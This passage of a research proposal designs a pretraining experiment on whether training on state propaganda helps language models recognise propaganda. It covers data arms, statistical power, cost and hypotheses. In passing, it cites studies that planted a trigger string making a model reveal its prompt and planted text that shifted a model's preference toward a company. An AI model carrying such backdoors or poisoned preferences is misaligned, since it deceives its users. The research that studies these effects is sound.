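| Propaganda | One government's messaging | "Far-sighted leadership has brought us 4% more wheat!" |
| Independent news | Independent reports of the same events | "Wheat rose 4%, but potatoes fell by half." |
| Rival propaganda | Half from that government, half from an opponent | The boast about wheat, and a hostile neighbour's "Famine stalks the regime" |
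| Labelled propaganda | The propaganda arm's texts, each with its source in front | "Source: national news agency, owned by the government", then the boast |
| Neutral rewrite | The propaganda arm's claims in plain language | "Wheat production rose 4%." |

A share of 2% is realistic, since 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media, and it is close to what the supply of text allows. Li, Haider and colleagues collected 2.35 million English pages from China's state outlets and 1.68 million from Vietnam's, all under government control according to the database they used. The two countries could serve as the opposing governments because they have rival claims in the South China Sea. About half of the whole dataset consists of duplicates. If that also holds for these pages, and a page averages 600 tokens, China's outlets would supply about 0.7 billion tokens and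 Vietnam's 0.5 billion. Russia and Ukraine disagree about much more, but the comparison of their outlets included only 4,066 English articles from the Ukrainian side, or two to three million tokens.

Researchers would have to remove state outlets and pages that copy them from the shared web text, or every arm would contain propaganda. Some propaganda will remain, so the experiment would compare less exposure to it with more. For each seed, the six models should start from the same random parameters and train on the shared text in the same order, with the added text inserted at the same points.

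### What each comparison rules out

Comparing propaganda with extra web text keeps the amount of text equal. Comparing it with independent news also keeps the subject the same, so if a gain is explained by how often the subject appears, models trained on independent news should improve just as much. The propaganda and independent news should cover the same events, which is a closer match than the topic matching Waight and colleagues used for scripted and unscripted news.

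Independent reports also contain facts that the government left out, so they differ from propaganda in content as well as tone. The neutral rewrite keeps the government's claims and omissions and changes only the language. If training on the rewrite helps a model recognise propaganda as much as training on the original does, the benefit doesn't come from persuasive wording. Researchers would need another language model to write the neutral rewrites, and machine-written prose has its own style. To check whether that style affects the results, they could have the same language model paraphrase some of the propaganda without changing its tone, and see whether training on the paraphrases gives the same results as training on the originals.

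The arm with rival propaganda tests whether a model benefits from disagreement, which makes identifying the speaker more useful for predicting the text. This arm contains only half as much text from the main government, so extra text from that government can't explain a better result, although the reduction could explain a worse one.

The labelled texts address a problem raised by Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors. He told Princeton's school of public affairs that language models "separate the message from the messenger" (Princeton SPIA, 2026). If labels help a model connect a message with its source, developers might do better to label propaganda than to filter it out or leave it unmarked.

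The label should name the outlet and its owner, not just the category "state media", because coarse labels made no noticeable difference in *Beyond URLs* (2025). In the same study, models that saw each page's web address or a fine-grained quality score needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary pretraining on 100 billion. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) attributes the benefit of such labels to their grouping of documents by source or topic. A label might then help even if the model doesn't understand it, and researchers could test this by replacing each outlet's name with a random code.

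*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) used another control that the other five arms should copy: it put the same empty marker in front of every text to check whether having anything in that position helps. It also describes dropping the labels for the last 10% of training, which would suit this experiment because the tests use unlabelled text.

Labels may also help much more on one test than on another. Li, Chen and colleagues put a sentence before each training text saying whether the text was toxic, then prompted the model with the sentence used for non-toxic text. Toxicity fell from 41.40 to 18.99 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.15 to 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts.

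### Outcomes to fix in advance

Six arms form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on six outcomes makes 90 comparisons. Even if the added text had no effect, four or five of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Researchers should therefore publish their main comparison, tests and thresholds before training begins. The best main comparison is propaganda against independent news, judged by the probe and by the test that crosses style with content.

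Researchers would train the probe to separate official messaging from other reports, then test it on outlets and governments absent from all six arms, with the usual controls for vocabulary and outlet.

To test steering, the experimenters would push each model along the direction they had found and record how often its answer about who wrote an article changed. They would set the steering strength separately for each model, so that loss on ordinary text rose by the same amount in all of them, say 0.05.

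The style-by-content test would count only texts whose style and content don't match. A model with a billion parameters may not follow instructions well enough for the test to work, so researchers could fine-tune every model on the same few hundred examples, covering all four combinations of style and content, and then test the models on other subjects and countries.

Random assignment can test whether training on a text helps a model complete its phrases. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) formed 7,814 pairs of documents that were similar in source, length and difficulty. They flipped a coin to decide which document in each pair to add to the training text of OLMo 2 1B, and held out the other. For previously unseen documents, a single exposure made each token about 2% more probable on average, relative to the held-out partner. Researchers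 could pair press releases in the same way and compare how well the model completes the added and held-out releases.

The slant of the answers is probably the easiest outcome to detect. For example, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* found a 14.4-point difference between the Wikipedia and Grokipedia copies, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.9.

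Standard benchmarks are not enough to test general ability, because the strong hypothesis predicts a better understanding of politics, persuasion and events. The test should also include questions, set in invented countries, about what a speaker wants and which facts would embarrass them. Some questions will be too hard for models of this size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that models with up to 410 million parameters did no better than chance on four of their eight benchmarks. A pilot should identify such tests and drop them. *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends averaging results over several saved versions of a model, which reduces noise without further training.

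Researchers should measure all six outcomes before post-training and again after giving every model the same post-training.

### What four hypotheses predict

The table gives the predictions for models trained on one government's propaganda:

| Outcome | Conceptual growth | More data on the subject | Memorisation | Shift of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on unseen outlets | More accurate than after independent news | More accurate than after web text, but not than after independent news | No gain, except on outlets from training | No gain |
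| Steering at equal loss | Larger change in whom the model names as the author | Same as after independent news | Mainly brings out familiar phrases | Makes answers more or less favourable without changing the named author |
| Style against content | More accurate when the two disagree | Same as after independent news | No gain, with errors on texts that contain familiar phrases | More errors in the government's favour |
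| Phrase completion | No particular change | Little difference between training releases and held-out ones | Much better on training releases | No particular change |
| Slant of answers | No particular change | Same as after independent news | Favourable mainly when the question resembles a release | More favourable on new questions too |
| General ability | Unchanged, or better if the strong hypothesis is right | Same as after independent news | Unchanged or slightly worse | Unchanged |

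Several of these hypotheses can be true at once. A model might memorise slogans, adopt the government's opinions and also become better at recognising the government's messaging. Given the results with scripted news, some shift of opinion is very likely, so slanted answers would not be evidence against conceptual growth. Better phrase completion could come from memorisation alone, so it would not be evidence of conceptual growth either.

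Surface fluency doesn't have its own column because it could raise probe scores just as conceptual growth would. But a model that has gained only fluency should fail when style and content disagree, so both main outcomes have to improve to show conceptual growth. If only the probe scores improve, the model has probably learned the style of official prose.

The other arms narrow down the cause of any improvement. If models trained on rival propaganda improve but those trained on one government's propaganda don't, the benefit comes from conflicting accounts. If propaganda helps only when it is labelled, exposure alone is not enough.

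### How many training runs?

Two models trained on identical text with different seeds will score slightly differently, so each arm needs several runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level, each arm needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For δ, a reasonable starting point is 0.9 points, roughly the gain in probe accuracy in the 4chan experiment. If σ is 0.5 points, then n = 15.68 × 0.25 / 0.81 = 4.8, or five runs per arm. If σ is 1.0, n is 19.4, or 20 runs.

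Both inputs are uncertain. The gain of 0.9 points came from a model trained on 25% toxic posts, and 2% propaganda may well have a smaller effect. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs needed. The formula also treats σ as known. With five runs per arm, researchers must estimate σ from the same results, which lowers the chance of detection to about 70%. Six runs per arm would bring that chance back to 80%.

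The assumed σ of 0.5 to 1.0 is plausible for pretraining. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average benchmark scores of three 3-billion-parameter models ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5, although their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a much larger σ, about 5 points, in reinforcement learning. At that σ, detecting a gain of 2 points would take about 99 runs per arm.

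None of these figures describes a probe for propaganda, so researchers need to run a pilot. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) warns that run counts based on six seeds are accurate only to an order of magnitude. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be almost 2.5 times the estimate from six runs, and the experiment would then need six times as many runs as planned. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend planning with the upper end of the pilot's confidence interval for the variance instead of the estimate.

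Using the same seeds in every arm can reduce the number of runs needed, because a seed that happens to produce a good model in one arm may do so in all six. Researchers then analyse the differences between models with the same seed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the formula for this paired comparison, n ≈ 8s²/δ², where s is the standard deviation of these differences. If the arms' results are unrelated, s² is 2σ² and the formula gives about the same n as before.

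The benefit of pairing varies between experiments. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared 8 and 16 repetitions of the training data in two experiments with six seeds each. A calculation from its published losses shows that pairing reduced the variance of the difference in loss by about 44% in one experiment and 20% in the other.

Some training runs also go wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, using ten random seeds for each. Probes for grammar, sentiment and other properties gave similar results across seeds, but two of the ten models at the largest size were outliers, with sudden jumps in their loss during training. Researchers should decide beforehand whether to replace such runs, so that they can't discard only those with unwelcome results.

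### What it would cost

Each run in the 4chan experiment finished within 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so it used at most 192 GPU-hours. Five runs in each of six arms would take at most 5,760 GPU-hours, or about $17,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Twenty runs per arm would take at most 23,040 GPU-hours, or about $69,000. Writing the neutral versions, matching the news reports and running the tests would cost extra.

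Another study suggests that this estimate is about right. Graf and colleagues pretrained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours on four H100 nodes. If each node had the usual eight GPUs, that is about 288 GPU-hours for more than twice as much text.

### Many experiments in one run

Putting several treatments into the same model takes less compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a version of OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in that single training run, which together changed 1.8% of the training text. One experiment added descriptions of fictional people and things to test what the model learned about them, another added answers to benchmark questions, and another planted a string of characters that later made the model reveal its prompt.

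Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings. These concerned test answers in the training text, planted triggers, the kinds of text that models memorise most easily, how quickly models forget a batch of text, and verbatim completion. In the verbatim completion experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the chosen passages word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training text. The phrase-completion test could mislead for the same reason, since a model could reconstruct a press release from its many rewordings. The experiments had little other effect on the model, which scored 55.15% on 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

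The method works only if the experiments don't influence one another's results. To check this before pretraining, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model on the text for one experiment at a time, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another. The same check did detect connections between benchmarks, as training on the answers to easy science questions improved accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 percentage points. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or change much of the training text.

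The six arms here all target the same behaviour. Suppose one model reads propaganda from one government, labelled propaganda from a second and neutral rewrites of a third's. If the unlabelled propaganda gives the model a general concept of official messaging, that concept should also help it with the other two governments. The better the concept generalises, the closer the measured difference between the treatments would get to zero.

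Such spillover can be large. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training a model on some scientific papers made other papers, which they had not added to the training text, more predictable by 0.042 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability). Training on a particular paper increased its predictability by only a further 0.023 nats per token.

Testing directly whether two treatments interact takes many runs. According to *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), it requires comparing four groups of models: those given neither treatment, only the first, only the second, or both. If σ is 0.5, detecting an interaction of 0.9 points with 80% power would require about ten runs per group, or 40 in total, compared with 30 in the basic design. In the paper's own test, the real uncertainty was 1.6 times what the formula predicted.

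A shared run is still useful for testing phrase completion and slant, which concern particular texts and governments. Researchers could assign six countries to six treatments in one model, then rotate the assignments over six runs so that every country receives every treatment once. This would take about 1,150 GPU-hours. The probe and the style-by-content test need separate models.

### Results that would refute each hypothesis

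The weak hypothesis is that exposure to propaganda helps a model recognise it. This would fail, for this model size and share of propaganda in the training text, if the propaganda arm did no better than the independent-news arm on either of the two main outcomes. If both arms beat the web-text arm by the same amount, the benefit would have come from training on text about the subject.

However, a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that there is no difference. Researchers have to choose the smallest gain that would matter and show that the true gain is smaller. Knopov and Shvai give the number of runs needed to show, with 80% power, that two equally good arms differ by less than a margin δ in either direction:

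n ≥ 2(1.645 + 1.28)²σ²/δ²

An equivalence test needs 22 runs per arm if the margin is 0.45 points, half the gain in the 4chan experiment, and σ is 0.5. Showing only that propaganda's advantage is below 0.45 points takes about 16 runs per arm. An equivalence test with too few runs is almost useless. In a comparison of two methods for training image models, Knopov and Shvai calculate that two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence, and that an 80% chance required twelve.

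A sensible compromise would be 22 runs each for propaganda and independent news, and six for each of the other four arms. That makes 68 runs and at most 13,056 GPU-hours.

The strong hypothesis, that exposure to propaganda improves a model's wider understanding, would fail if the propaganda models were no better than the independent-news models at answering questions about motives, politics and events, even if they were better at recognising official messaging. The same standard of proof applies, but a separate pilot study is needed to set the margin for these questions. If only the rival-propaganda models did better on them, researchers could attribute the improvement to conflicting accounts, then test whether conflicting independent reports work just as well.

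### What would remain uncertain

Larger models might respond differently. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the effects of changes to the training text generally grew with model size, and that only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve the added mathematics problems. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that larger models trained with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while small ones never did, and that predictions of rare words were less consistent than those of common ones. Rare concepts may be similarly unstable in small models. Repeating the main comparison at two or three sizes would show whether the result changes with size, but extrapolating to models hundreds of times larger would still be a guess.

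Later training might also remove the effects, and existing results differ on how much survives. After Banaei and colleagues put their models through the full official post-training for OLMo 2 1B, 89% of the average effect on the added documents' probabilities remained. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, planted text making up 0.1% of pretraining raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, and fine-tuning reduced this to 2.6. Traces of a text may therefore last much longer than the preferences a model learned from it. It is unknown whether a concept of propaganda would last, and commercial post-training is far more extensive than anything this experiment could include.

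People will also disagree about whether the added text is propaganda. The database used for the proposed texts classifies outlets by who controls them, so Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled, and so do football results from any controlled outlet. Its labels also change, and when the US government's foreign broadcasters were reclassified, the share of US state-media pages in English that counted as controlled rose from zero to 58.3%. Independent outlets can also run campaigns, which would make the independent-news arm a less neutral control.

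Researchers could repeat the analysis on several sets of test articles, each selected using a different definition of propaganda. The definitions could depend on whether the text follows a traceable government script, who controls the outlet, or whether the text uses persuasive techniques. If the result holds for every set, the choice of definition matters little. If it holds only for scripted articles, the model may have learned to recognise scripts, and someone who defines propaganda by its purpose could reasonably say that the experiment tested something else.
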